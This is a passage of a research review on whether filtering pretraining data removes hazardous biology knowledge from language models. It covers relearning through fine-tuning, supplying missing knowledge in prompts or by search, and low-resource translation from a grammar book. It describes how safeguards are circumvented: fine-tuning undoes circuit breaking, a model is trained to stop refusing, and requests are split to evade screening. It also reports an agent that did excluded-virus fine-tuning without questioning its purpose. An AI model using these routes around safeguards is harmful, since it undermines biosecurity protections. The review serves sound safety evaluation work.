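The largest *DETER* model needed 0.10 million tokens to catch up, which is about 75,000 words, the length of a novel. Nobody could learn medicine from that little text, even if it were all journal articles, so learning from the articles can't be the only way the model caught up.

The most likely explanation is that the fine-tuning text resembled the test text. Both came from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, whereas the unfiltered model had learned its medicine from educational web pages. A little fine-tuning on PubMed teaches a model how such articles begin, report numbers and cite earlier work. Only the filtered model received this fine-tuning, so it could reach the same loss while knowing less medicine. Fine-tuning on permitted proteins had a similar effect, since the filtered model's unfiltered twin could make much of the same gain.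 To remove this advantage, researchers would have to fine-tune both twins on the same articles and see when the gap between them closes.

EleutherAI's questions are harder to answer by imitating style, because a model that has learned to write like a virology paper still can't identify which mutation appeared in a particular experiment. EleutherAI's unfiltered model had also trained on about 27 times as much text as the largest one in *DETER*, so the filtered model probably had more to catch up on.

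Relearning viral proteins took the most data, even though the test again measured loss. The unfiltered protein model had trained on sequences from the same database as the test, so the filtered model gained no advantage from practice with the format. But loss is sometimes the harder criterion to meet. A filtered model with 3 billion parameters recovered its ability to predict the effects of mutations after 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs of computation (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), but it took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs to recover its loss on viral proteins.

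The recovery appears more than superficial. Maiwald and colleagues further trained an unfiltered model and a filtered model that had relearned the viral sequences, using the same laboratory measurements for both. Their rank correlations on viral proteins ended within 0.001 of each other, while a filtered model that had not relearned the sequences ended 0.063 lower.

Larger initial gaps did not always take longer to close. Proteins from viruses that infect humans, mostly retroviruses, had the largest gap, but the 650-million-parameter filtered model had caught up on them by the first check, after at most 0.6 exaFLOPs. Bacteriophages and unclassified viruses took more than 4 exaFLOPs. The unfiltered model predicts retroviruses best, so they may just be easy to learn.

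### Whether larger models relearn from less text

Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models need a smaller share of their pretraining compute to catch up. Maiwald and colleagues found that the share of pretraining tokens needed grows with model size, and they say this contradicts the earlier result. Much of the conflict arises because the two teams divide by different quantities.

Rathi and Radford gave their largest model about 30 times as much pretraining text as their smallest. Even if every model needed the same number of tokens to relearn medicine, that number as a share of pretraining text would be about 30 times smaller for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining text, so their share rises whenever relearning takes more tokens.

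The results in *DETER* show both trends in a single set of models. Its researchers also used about 20 pretraining tokens per parameter, which gives the following shares:

| Parameters | Document filtering, tokens to relearn | Per million pretraining tokens | Token removal, tokens to relearn | Per million pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 58 | 0.16 million | 71 |
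| 224 million | 0.12 million | 27 | 0.18 million | 40 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 12 | 0.18 million | 17 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 5 | 0.23 million | 11 |

With token removal, the largest model needed 44% more text to relearn than the smallest, but its share was less than a sixth of the smallest model's. (The researchers removed more tokens at the largest size, which may explain the last increase in text.) The share Rathi and Radford report can therefore fall even while the number of tokens rises.

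The number of tokens a model needs to relearn is the better measure of what it has left to learn, but how that number changes with model size is unclear. In *DETER*, it fell slightly with size after document filtering. For viral proteins, it at least doubled between 150 million and 650 million parameters. The change from 650 million to 3 billion is uncertain because Maiwald and colleagues tested the 3-billion-parameter model at only a few points during relearning. After adjusting for the 4.1 times as much computation that model uses per token, its range for recovering the loss extends both below and above the 650-million-parameter model's range. The larger model did need more data to recover on mutation effects.

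The number of tokens depends on two things that can both grow with model size. As a rough approximation,

*n* ≈ Δ / *r*

where *n* is the number of tokens needed, Δ is the initial gap and *r* is the average improvement per token. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to need fewer tokens. Their larger models did improve faster per step, but filtering had also left them further behind, and the wider gap outweighed the faster learning. In *DETER*, the gap on medical questions hardly changed with size after document filtering and widened after token removal, and the tokens needed followed the same pattern.

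Marosi and Antal found the opposite balance, in which better models had a larger deficit but needed less data to close it. No one has yet explained why their result differs from the one for proteins. The studies differ in subject, criterion and training budget. Researchers could answer at least part of the question by training a series of models that varies size and pretraining text separately, and by reporting the number of tokens as well as the share.

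### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

Relearning speed is most informative when it distinguishes a model that lacks knowledge from one that has it but doesn't show it. EleutherAI's researchers also tried circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles soon undid it. Those articles taught almost no virology, so the model must already have had the knowledge. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores.

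Unrelated fine-tuning brought out biology knowledge after circuit breaking, but not in the filtered models. This is some evidence that the filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models had not reconstructed much of the missing biology. If they had inferred it during pretraining but been unable to express it in answers, the fine-tuning might have brought it out too. However, inferred knowledge could be harder to bring out than knowledge that a safeguard has scrambled.

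Rathi and Radford show that a model's starting loss can be a misleading guide to how fast it relearns. They applied RMU, a method that trains a finished model to give jumbled internal representations of a chosen subject, to unfiltered models. Afterwards a model's loss on medical text was 10.73, three times that of the model trained with token removal and close to the 11.5 it would get by guessing evenly among its roughly 100,000 possible tokens. But the loss fell sharply within a few steps of fine-tuning. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed two thirds as much text as the document-filtered model to match the unfiltered one, and a thirteenth as much as the model trained with token removal.

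*DETER* gives reason to doubt that slow relearning always means a model lacks the knowledge. Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL pretrained models on filtered text and, at intervals, also trained them to assign lower probability to some of the removed medical documents, which they call suppression. At 1.03 billion parameters, the suppressed model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as after filtering alone. At 113 million parameters, it needed only 3 times as many.

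Both kinds of model had trained on the same permitted text, so they had the same chances to infer medicine from it. The 20-fold difference must therefore come from what suppression did to the parameters. Suppression may have removed medical knowledge that the filtered model had picked up, or it may have changed the parameters in a way that makes medicine harder to learn. The relearning speed alone isn't enough to tell which happened. However, loss on biology questions was 0.59 above the unfiltered model's after suppression, compared with 0.44 after filtering alone, which suggests that suppression also disturbed some neighbouring knowledge.

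Starting loss was an even poorer guide to relearning speed in a smaller experiment by the same researchers, which compared two ways of running the suppression at 113 million parameters. One raised the loss on medical articles by 0.47 and the other by 10.99, yet both models then needed about 1.6 times as much text to relearn as a model that had only been filtered.

Fast relearning is also ambiguous. A model may catch up quickly because it has already inferred most of the subject, because it learns any subject quickly, or because answers can score well on style. Larger models tend to learn everything from fewer examples, so a larger model's speed on virology is evidence of reconstruction only if the model learns virology faster than a comparable subject for which its training data provided no background. None of the five studies includes that control.

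### Learning part of a subject

Improvement on material that the fine-tuning data left out would be a stronger sign of hidden structure. If a model has worked out most of a subject, fine-tuning it on a few documents about one part should also improve its performance on the rest. If it has to read each fact to learn it, the improvement should be mostly limited to what those documents cover.

Black and colleagues come closest to testing this. They collected 122 genomes of viruses that infect humans, trained the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 on 110 of them and held out the other 12. Guessing evenly among the four letters of DNA gives a perplexity of 4. Training lowered the median perplexity from 3.84 to 2.16 on the 110 training genomes, but only from 3.83 to 3.55 on the 12 held-out genomes. Measured in loss, the improvement on the held-out genomes was about 13% of the improvement on the training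 genomes.

Even that 13% may overstate what the model learned about human viruses. A control version that Black and colleagues trained on bacteriophages reached 3.73 on the same 12 genomes, which was not significantly different from 3.55. They had also shortened the stretch of DNA that the model could read at once, which may have harmed it, so both versions may have improved partly by recovering from that change.

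Transfer was slightly greater in a second test, in which the models had to separate two classes of mutation in a protein from a virus absent from all their training data. The score is the probability that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. The original model and the control did no better than guessing. The model trained on human viruses scored 0.59, compared with 0.8 for a tool built for the task.

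These results fit the exposure view better than the inference view. If Evo 2 had already inferred most of what distinguishes human viruses, 110 examples should have been enough for it to apply that knowledge to new ones. But viruses are so varied that 12 of them may have little in common with the other 110, and without a version trained on unfiltered data, we can't tell how well a model of this design could have done.

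In a related test on proteins, Maiwald and colleagues left retroviruses out of the relearning data. Relearning the other viral families took about as much training as it had with retroviruses included, so the retroviral sequences had contributed little to it.

### What zero mutual information leaves open

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows why even a filter that missed nothing would not guarantee that the model contains no information about the excluded subject, only something narrower.

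Let *D*<sub>H</sub> be the set of harmful documents that the filter removes and Θ the parameters of the trained model. The mutual information between them is

*I*(*D*<sub>H</sub>; Θ) = *H*(*D*<sub>H</sub>) − *H*(*D*<sub>H</sub> | Θ)

Here *H*(*D*<sub>H</sub>) is the uncertainty about which documents are in the set, and *H*(*D*<sub>H</sub> | Θ) is the uncertainty that remains after inspecting the parameters. If inspecting them doesn't reduce the uncertainty, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero.

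Rosati and colleagues treat the harmful and permitted documents as independent random samples from two fixed sources. With complete filtering, the training procedure uses only the permitted sample. No amount of processing can create information about a sample that the input does not depend on, so

*I*(*D*<sub>H</sub>; Θ) = 0

This holds for a model of any size, however capable it is of inference.

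The equation applies only to the particular documents that were removed, not to how well the model could predict similar ones. Suppose a filter removes clockmakers' notebooks that record pendulum lengths and measured swing times, and each time follows the pendulum formula plus a small random error. A model trained on the remaining physics texts can learn the formula. Its parameters contain no information about which lengths the clockmakers chose or what errors they made, so the mutual information is zero. Yet given a length, the model can predict the swing time to within the error, and it would need only a few notebooks to learn how clockmakers write down their results.

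If the notebooks instead list customers' names and the prices they paid, the mutual information is again zero, but knowing physics doesn't help, and the model would have to read every entry. The two filtered models would relearn at very different speeds, even though this measure doesn't distinguish them. In the first case, the source of the documents follows a rule that the model has already learned from permitted text, without any contact with the sample.

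Rosati and colleagues make the same point more generally, arguing that permitted data can support a harmful task even when it is statistically independent of any fresh sample of harmful documents. They conclude that mutual information alone cannot guarantee slow relearning. Their argument shows that reconstruction is possible even with perfect filtering, but not that it happens or that it becomes more common as models grow.

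Real corpora also break the assumption of independence. A history of horology may quote one of the notebooks, so that the permitted sample carries information about the removed sample. The quotation is text that the filter missed, and it would speed up relearning as a rule learned from physics would.

Removing adjacent data as well would help show how much of a model's relearning speed comes from such background. Researchers could teach the subject to two filtered models of the same size, one originally trained with the adjacent data and one without, and count the extra tokens the second needs to relearn it. If the inference view is right, that number should grow with model size. Maiwald and colleagues already have such pairs of protein models at all five sizes.

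## Putting the missing information in the prompt or a search tool

Making a filtered model relearn a subject requires access to its parameters and often a lot of text. But a user may only need to paste the right paragraph into the prompt to get an answer to one question. On the context view, filtering does little to prevent this.

### The open-book test

EleutherAI's researchers tested this on their 6.9-billion-parameter models. They took the abstracts of 1,000 papers that specialists had labelled as biothreat proxy knowledge and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a four-option question from each. They wanted questions an expert could answer from memory and a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model answered the questions both closed-book and with the abstract in the prompt.

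The filtered model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when it had no text to consult. When it was given the abstract, it did almost as well as the unfiltered model. In their summary of the study, EleutherAI's researchers suggest that a small gap remained because a model may do best when it can combine a passage with what it already knows.

Finding an answer in a passage is much easier than using the passage to solve a new problem. A model trained on data that never mentioned scurvy can say what cures it if the prompt states that lemon juice does. To say whether fresh potatoes would work too, the model has to connect the passage with information about vitamin C from its training. The researchers asked Claude for questions whose answers were in the abstract, but also for questions that required deep understanding and solid background knowledge. If Claude wrote questions that required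 background knowledge, the filtered model must have supplied some of it itself. If the questions were as trivial as the researchers intended, the high score mainly shows that the filtered model could still find answers in a passage.

Examples from the same subject helped the filtered models much less than the answer itself did. The filtered models gained little from having 16 other biology questions and their answers in the prompt, especially on the completion test.

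The models did not have a search tool. The researchers gave them the right abstract every time, which they compare to perfect retrieval. Real searches sometimes fail, and the model must then rely on what it learned in training. If a search finds the right passage with probability *r*, the model answers correctly with probability *a* when it has the passage, and with probability *k* when it doesn't, then its expected score is

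*ra* + (1 − *r*)*k*

In an invented example, *r* is 80% and *a* is 95% for both models, while *k* is 60% for the unfiltered model and 25% for the filtered one. The unfiltered model scores 88% and the filtered model 81%, so searching reduces a 35-point gap to 7 points. But a model trained without data on a subject may search for it badly. Rathi and Radford's filtered models interpreted a question about colds as one about temperature, and a model that made this mistake might search for weather information instead of information about the illness. If the filtered model finds the right passage only 60% of the time, it scores 67%, and the gap is 21 points.

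The test used only one model size, so it can't show whether the open-book gap shrinks as models grow. Researchers could check this by giving matched pairs of models at several sizes the same open-book questions, including some that the passage helps with but doesn't answer.

### Safeguards that affect reading

Circuit breaking adds small sets of weights to a finished model and trains them to leave its internal representations of harmless text unchanged, but to push its representations of harmful text in a direction unrelated to the original one. The added weights also change how the model represents harmful text that a user supplies in the prompt.

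Circuit breaking made EleutherAI's filtered models less able to answer the open-book questions correctly, even though the prompt contained the answers. None of the defences that EleutherAI's researchers tested withstood fine-tuning combined with text supplied in the prompt.

Unlearning methods, which train a finished model to lose chosen knowledge, often unintentionally damage its ability to use text in the prompt. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) taught two models facts about fictional authors and then applied six unlearning methods. They asked about the forgotten facts with and without the relevant text in the prompt, and had a language model grade the answers from 0 to 1. All six methods made the models worse at using the supplied text. RMU, which scrambles internal representations, reduced the score to below 0.05. In one example, the prompt included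 an explanation of how an author drew on his childhood in Kuwait City, but the smaller model still gave a wrong or meaningless answer after five of the six methods.

Peng and colleagues consider this a fault because users may legitimately paste copyrighted books or personal records into a prompt, even if a developer has had to remove them from the model. They changed the training to reward a model for answering as the original model did whenever the prompt contains the forgotten fact. This raised RMU's scores to 0.99 on Gemma 2B and 0.97 on Qwen3 8B. Across the three methods they modified, scores without the supplied text changed by only two or three points on average.

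Filtering removes a fact from a model's memory but leaves the model able to use that fact when it appears in the prompt or in search results. This suits developers who filter for copyright reasons but is a problem for those who filter for safety. A company that hosts its own model can add circuit breaking to impair this ability too, but that gives little protection in an open-weight model that users can fine-tune.

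### Describing a missing concept

In the open-book test, the prompt contained the whole answer. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that a user may need to supply much less. "Ununlearning" is their term for using the prompt to give a model knowledge that a developer removed or that the model never had.

In their example, a developer wants a model to know nothing about tigers. The developer removes every mention of them, but the model still knows about cats, large animals and stripes. Removing stripes as well would damage what it knows about zebras. A user can explain that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again.

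Shumailov and colleagues point out that even perfect unlearning would not stop a model from using the missing information when it is supplied in the prompt. At best, unlearning produces a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the material. A filter with no errors would also produce such a model, so their argument applies fully to filtering.

How much knowledge a description restores depends on how much the model can infer from it. Told that a tiger is "a big, striped cat", a model might infer that tigers eat meat and hunt by stealth. It could not infer that they live in Asia or how many remain in the wild, so the user would have to supply those facts. Shumailov and colleagues report no experiment, and they acknowledge that models can't solve every task perfectly from a description.

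This argument combines the context and inference views, because the user supplies part of the knowledge and the model infers the rest. If larger models infer more, they should need shorter descriptions. Researchers could test this by measuring how much prompt text filtered models of different sizes need to reach the same score.

### A large filtered model with a web browser

In August 2025, OpenAI tested a much larger filtered model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing its parameters, which number about 120 billion. The company had filtered the pretraining text for hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, estimated what a skilled attacker with a budget of millions of dollars could do with the model. They trained it to stop refusing requests,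 do better at biology and use a web browser more effectively.

The resulting model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On a separate set of tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach the company's "High" level of capability, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

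METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement and found that OpenAI had not published its criteria for that level. METR also notes that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations. A score below o3's is therefore only modest reassurance about the filtered model.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and to the model no longer refusing requests. In cybersecurity, the model had not refused before, and browsing hardly helped. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts at the exercises, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early. Looking up missing facts wouldn't give it the skill to carry out a long task. However, the researchers had also blocked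 websites that contained solutions to the exercises, which made browsing less useful than it might have been.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose developers had not cut its biology data in the same way. Once both models had stopped refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. This does not establish that a large model reconstructed missing knowledge, because halving the dataset did not remove the subject, and the remaining half probably still contained many of the same facts. The comparison also did not isolate the effect of removing the hazardous documents.

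The study also can't show how far the browser made up for the filter. That would require testing gpt-oss and an otherwise identical unfiltered model, each with and without browsing. Wallace and colleagues did not train the model on the documents the filter had removed, and they acknowledge that doing so might have improved its scores further.

### What the model adds to the document

EleutherAI's researchers object that a user with a search tool has less need of the model, which is a good reply to their own open-book result. They designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, so a model that answers them saves that reader little work.

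The reply is weaker when the answer is spread over many documents or when the user doesn't know what to look for. To measure how much a filtered model helps, researchers would have to compare people who have only the documents with people who also have the model. A third group with an unfiltered model would show how much of the benefit the filter prevents. The EleutherAI and OpenAI studies tested models alone.

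The reply also depends on the person doing the searching, but an agent can search by itself. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes a small experiment in which Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no experience in biology, used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to repeat the earlier study. In that study, Black and colleagues had fine-tuned Evo 2 on the kind of virus its developers had excluded. They had withheld their dataset, but the agent assembled a similar one from public sources and did most of the technical work over a weekend.

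Median perplexity fell from 3.61 to 2.44 on the viruses used for fine-tuning. On a small set of other viruses it fell from 3.60 to 3.09, a change that could be due to chance. Righetti and colleagues think the risk of misuse from the resulting model is low, partly because better models are already public. They also caution that Lukosiute had access to published training code that the earlier team lacked, so the experiment doesn't measure how much time the agent saved.

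This was relearning, not in-context learning, because the excluded data ended up in Evo 2's parameters. But it counts against the argument that users must find the missing material themselves. An agent that can find the material for fine-tuning could also find it and read it in context, and an agent built on an open-weight model could do so without any company monitoring it.

### Watching what the model reads

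A filtered model has to get the missing knowledge from its prompt, a search or its own written reasoning, and a company that hosts the model can inspect all three. Filtering can therefore help a hosted service even if the model can still use text supplied to it.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also screen a model's inputs and outputs. They doubt that screening can catch everything, because whether a text is harmful depends on its context, and a user can split a forbidden request into parts that look innocent. Refusals may also reveal which requests would lead to something dangerous. EleutherAI's researchers likewise expect classifiers to stop many attacks but not all.

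Agents make screening harder because they may read hundreds of pages for one task, most of them harmless on their own. In Lukosiute's experiment, the agent never refused or asked what the work was for. Because the risk was low, it may have been right to continue. But Righetti and colleagues think current checks may overlook this kind of work, and they want companies to extend their safety tests and classifiers to cover it.

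Developers can't screen an open-weight model that runs on someone else's computers, so they have to rely on the missing knowledge being hard to find or hard to use.

### Restricted libraries for trusted users

EleutherAI's proposal to give only trusted users a library of sensitive documents works only if other users can't get the documents elsewhere. The abstracts in the open-book test came from published papers, which anyone could paste into a prompt. If the model can search the web, the company would have to screen its search results as well as its training data, and some relevant pages would probably get through. With an open-weight model, a private library helps trusted users but doesn't limit which documents other people can supply.

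Access controls on the data itself would also work against open-weight models and independent agents, as long as the data stayed private. Righetti and colleagues favour such controls for the most worrying new biological datasets, and cite a proposal to require proof of identity and approval of the intended use. Access controls can't withdraw documents that are already public, so they suit future discoveries better than textbook knowledge.

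A company could instead give trusted users a separate model that has the sensitive knowledge in its parameters. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes this as an advantage of methods that confine a subject to a small part of a model during training. The company can keep that part for trusted users and delete it for everyone else. Shilov and colleagues produced both versions from a single training run. In one configuration designed for this purpose, the full version had a compute penalty of 30% on biology and 3% on related subjects. The version for general use still lost most of its biology knowledge.

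The separate model would not have to look up every fact, but anyone who stole its parameters would also get the sensitive knowledge. A company with a filtered model and a library could store and protect the two separately. However, a virologist would want more than answers to single questions. The filtered model would have to learn enough from the documents to use many of them together on a problem that none of them solves alone.

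## Learning an absent subject from a long reference text

To test whether a model can learn a whole subject from its prompt, researchers give it a manual on something its training data barely covered, then set problems that the manual doesn't answer directly. If the manual stated the answers, the problems would test little more than reading. The best-known of these experiments uses a language with fewer than 200 speakers.

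### Room for a book in the prompt

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once, including both the prompt and the answer. GPT-2's window held 1,024 tokens, or about two pages. A standard model compares each token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. A prompt of 1,000 tokens requires about half a million comparisons, and one of 100,000 tokens requires about five billion. The model also keeps a set of numbers in memory for every token it has read.

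Developers have since reduced the memory and computation that long texts require, and have trained models on longer texts. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a summary of published information about Meta's Llama 4 models, describes a separate training stage for long texts and changes to how the models track each token's position. *RealCLI* (2026) lists several models from 2026 with windows of a million tokens. Their designs include sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones, and compression of the stored numbers.

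A model with a long context window doesn't necessarily use all of it well. *ATLAS* (2026) reports that the ranking of 26 tested models changed between 128,000 and 1 million tokens.

### Kalamang

*A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer et al., 2023) uses Kalamang, an endangered language of western New Guinea, in Indonesia. Ruder explains in *True Zero-shot MT* that Kalamang is essentially absent from training data and has no close relative with many speakers, so a model can't rely on knowledge of a similar language. Kalamang is written in the Latin alphabet, so models don't have to learn unfamiliar letters.

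The benchmark supplies a 500-page grammar, a word list and, according to *Cartridges* (2025), 375 sentences with English translations. The full-book version in *Cartridges++* (2026) is 138,435 tokens long. The full book was too long for most models in 2023, so Tanzer and colleagues also prepared excerpts of about 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

Tanzer served as the human comparison. After reading the grammar for more than ten hours, Tanzer translated the test sentences over several weeks, with the example sentences and the internet for reference.

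Translations are usually scored from 0 to 100 with chrF, which measures how many short runs of letters a translation shares with a reference translation. Nonsense can score above 10 because any two texts in the same alphabet share some letters. Every model in the original study did worse than Tanzer, and Anthropic's Claude 2 came closest. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for translation into Kalamang of 45.8 for the best model and 57.0 for Tanzer.

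In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose million-token context window could hold the whole book. Gemini scored 59.1. Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation* quotes Google's estimate that the model translated "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content". It also quotes a sceptic who asked whether any of the 200 speakers had judged the results.

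Sources disagree about whether Gemini beat the human learner. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, say it fell short. The two-point difference is too small to support either view, because the test has only 50 sentences in each direction. When Shaw and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, they estimated a standard deviation of about three points.

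### Explanations and examples

A grammar book contains explanations of how the language works and translated sentences that illustrate them. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues separated the two and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. They pooled the test sentences into a set of 100 and scored the translations with chrF++, which also counts matching words and word pairs. These scores are not comparable with the chrF scores above.

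| Material in the prompt | Length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Translated examples from the book | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations from the book | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentences | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

For translation into English, the examples alone did as well as the whole book. For translation into Kalamang, the explanations seemed to add 3.6 points, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when the researchers laid out the examples more clearly, with a word-by-word analysis of each. The explanations alone did worse than a word list a ninth as long.

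One sentence in the book begins *bal se sorat na*, which means "the dog ate the fish". A model can copy the words for "dog" and "fish", the object ending *-at* and the verb's position from this sentence, without reading the chapters that explain them. Aycock and colleagues could predict a prompt's score from the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in it. The explanations scored no higher than this share predicted, so they may have helped mostly through the Kalamang words they mention.

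The researchers then fine-tuned NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the book's sentences, which took an hour on one graphics processor. The model scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but did worse into English, at 28.6. A small specialised model that had never read a grammatical explanation could therefore match much of Gemini's success at writing Kalamang.

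Aycock and colleagues also question the comparison with a human, because Google had the learner, who was not fluent, rate both Gemini's translations and the learner's own. They add that the book was written to describe the language to linguists rather than to teach it. A textbook written for learners might work better.

Hus and Anastasopoulos found much the same with GPT-4 Turbo in a follow-up on 16 languages. Shaw and colleagues report that the model did better with only the dictionary and translated sentences than with the full grammar in all but three cases. *Speaking of Language* (2026), an overview of this research, nevertheless describes the translations from Kalamang and two other languages into English, made with a dictionary and the full grammar, as almost usable.

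### Two replies with invented languages

Tests on Kalamang can't fully separate the effect of rules from the effect of examples, because a model may recognise a word or guess a plausible sentence. Two groups of researchers therefore created languages that could not have been in any model's training data.

Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, replaced the letters of French and Latin using a cipher that kept the grammatical patterns intact. They used a new key for each of 1,400 test items and checked that several models could not break the cipher. Every prompt to GPT-4o mini included the dictionary entries it needed. Some prompts added translated examples, and others added the passage of grammar that contained those examples and explained them. The table shows how often the model translated correctly into the invented language after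 writing out its reasoning:

| What the model had to form | With examples | With examples and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns | 15% | 66% |
| Plural nouns with masculine adjectives | 2.5% | 31% |
| Plural nouns with feminine adjectives | 0% | 3% |
| Verbs | 6% | 20% |
| Verbs with plural nouns | 0% | 8% |
| Past participles that agree with a plural noun | 0% | 0% |

The model did use the explanations, but only for simple rules. The dictionary listed adjectives in the masculine, so forming a feminine plural took one more step than forming a masculine plural, and this extra step cut accuracy from 31% to 3%. Fine-tuning on worked solutions raised accuracy to between 76% and 98% on the French-based languages, but accuracy stayed at 3% or below on the Latin-based ones. The fine-tuning had therefore taught the model to apply rules like those of French but had not made it better at learning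 grammar in general.

Petty and colleagues left out the examples. They generated pairs of artificial languages from rules that define both at once. For instance, a rule might put the verb before its object in the first language and after it in the second. The model received a sentence to translate and the complete set of rules, including the vocabulary, which was new in every case. Each sentence had a known correct translation, so the researchers could count exact matches.

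GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were nearly perfect on the shortest sentences and smallest grammars. Accuracy fell as sentences grew longer, and it fell sharply as the grammars grew towards several thousand rules, the size the researchers think a human language needs. The most common mistakes included choosing the wrong word from the vocabulary and leaving a word untranslated. Changing the word order made almost no difference, so applying a syntax rule was easier than finding the right vocabulary entry every time. As in the toy calculation for long inferences, small error rates add up over a long sentence.

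These results weaken the claim that models can't use explanations, but they are compatible with what Aycock and colleagues measured. Marmonier and colleagues supplied only the relevant passage, while Aycock and colleagues supplied 81,000 words, most of which had nothing to do with any given sentence. Models seem able to follow a short, relevant rule long before they can find and combine the right rules from a whole book.

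Petty and colleagues also found that scores based on overlapping text, such as chrF++, greatly overstate how often translations are correct. A Kalamang score of 59 therefore doesn't mean that a model translated 59% of the sentences correctly.

### Newer models and larger models

Shaw and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on Kalamang with and without each kind of material. It scored 17.4 chrF with neither, 44.7 with the grammar, 56.7 with the translated sentences and 58.2 with both. Adding the grammar to the sentences raised the score by less than the standard deviation.

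They then tried Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers in and around Nigeria but little digital text. They scanned a printed grammar from 1981 that nobody had digitised, so it could not have been in GPT-4.1's training data. Kanuri was not entirely absent from the internet, since Google Translate added it in 2024. The test sentences were longer and more natural than the Kalamang ones, and GPT-4.1 did far worse on them. On general sentences it scored 13.6 without materials, 17.7 with a dictionary and the full grammar, and 19.2 with a dictionary and the translated sentences.

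A linguist who worked from the dictionary and grammar scored 19.3. Readers who compared the translations with native speakers' versions for meaning also rated the linguist and the model about equally. The low score may therefore reflect how little anyone can learn about a language from these books, as well as any weakness in the model.

*A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models still know almost no Kalamang. Without reference materials, GPT-5.2 scored 12.0 chrF++ translating into English, compared with 11.3 for GPT-4.1, although the grammar has been public since 2022. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash relevant sections of the grammar raised its score from 11.3 to 27.8. The test sentences also came from the grammar, so the 27.8 would be inflated if any of those sections quoted them. Fine-tuning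 the same model on several hundred sentences from the grammar raised its score only to 12.7.

The same method barely worked for two other languages. For Mandan, a critically endangered language of North Dakota that puts much of a sentence into a single word, sections of a grammar raised the score from 10.5 to 11.2. For Tuatschin, a dialect of Romansh in Switzerland, they raised it from 22.3 to 23.5. Ravikumar and colleagues suggest that a grammar helps most when a model has no prior knowledge of the language. That fits Kalamang and Tuatschin but not Mandan, since the models had no prior knowledge of Mandan either. Mandan's complicated word forms are a likelier reason for its small gain, given how quickly GPT-4o mini failed as steps were added.

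Few of these studies measure the effect of size. The closest to a controlled comparison is Meta's *Llama 4* page, which gives chrF scores for Scout and Maverick, two models that Meta released together. Microsoft Azure's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* page lists 16 experts for Scout and 128 for Maverick. Experts are alternative blocks of parameters, and only a few of them process each token. Maverick is therefore larger in total, but both models use about 17 billion parameters at a time.

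| Material | Scout, into Kalamang | Maverick, into Kalamang | Scout, into English | Maverick, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the book | 42.2 | 54.0 | 36.6 | 46.4 |
| Whole book | 39.7 | 50.8 | 36.3 | 46.7 |

Maverick scored about 10 to 12 points higher than Scout throughout, even though Scout's context window of 10 million tokens is ten times as long. Meta gives no scores without the book, but other models can translate so little Kalamang without it that most of this difference probably comes from better use of the text. Neither model gained from the second half of the book.

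Aycock and colleagues found a similar pattern. When given the book's translated examples, Gemini 1.5 Flash improved by 19.8 points at translating into Kalamang, while Llama 3.1 8B improved by 7. These models come from different companies, so size is only one possible reason for the difference.

### Unfamiliar programming languages

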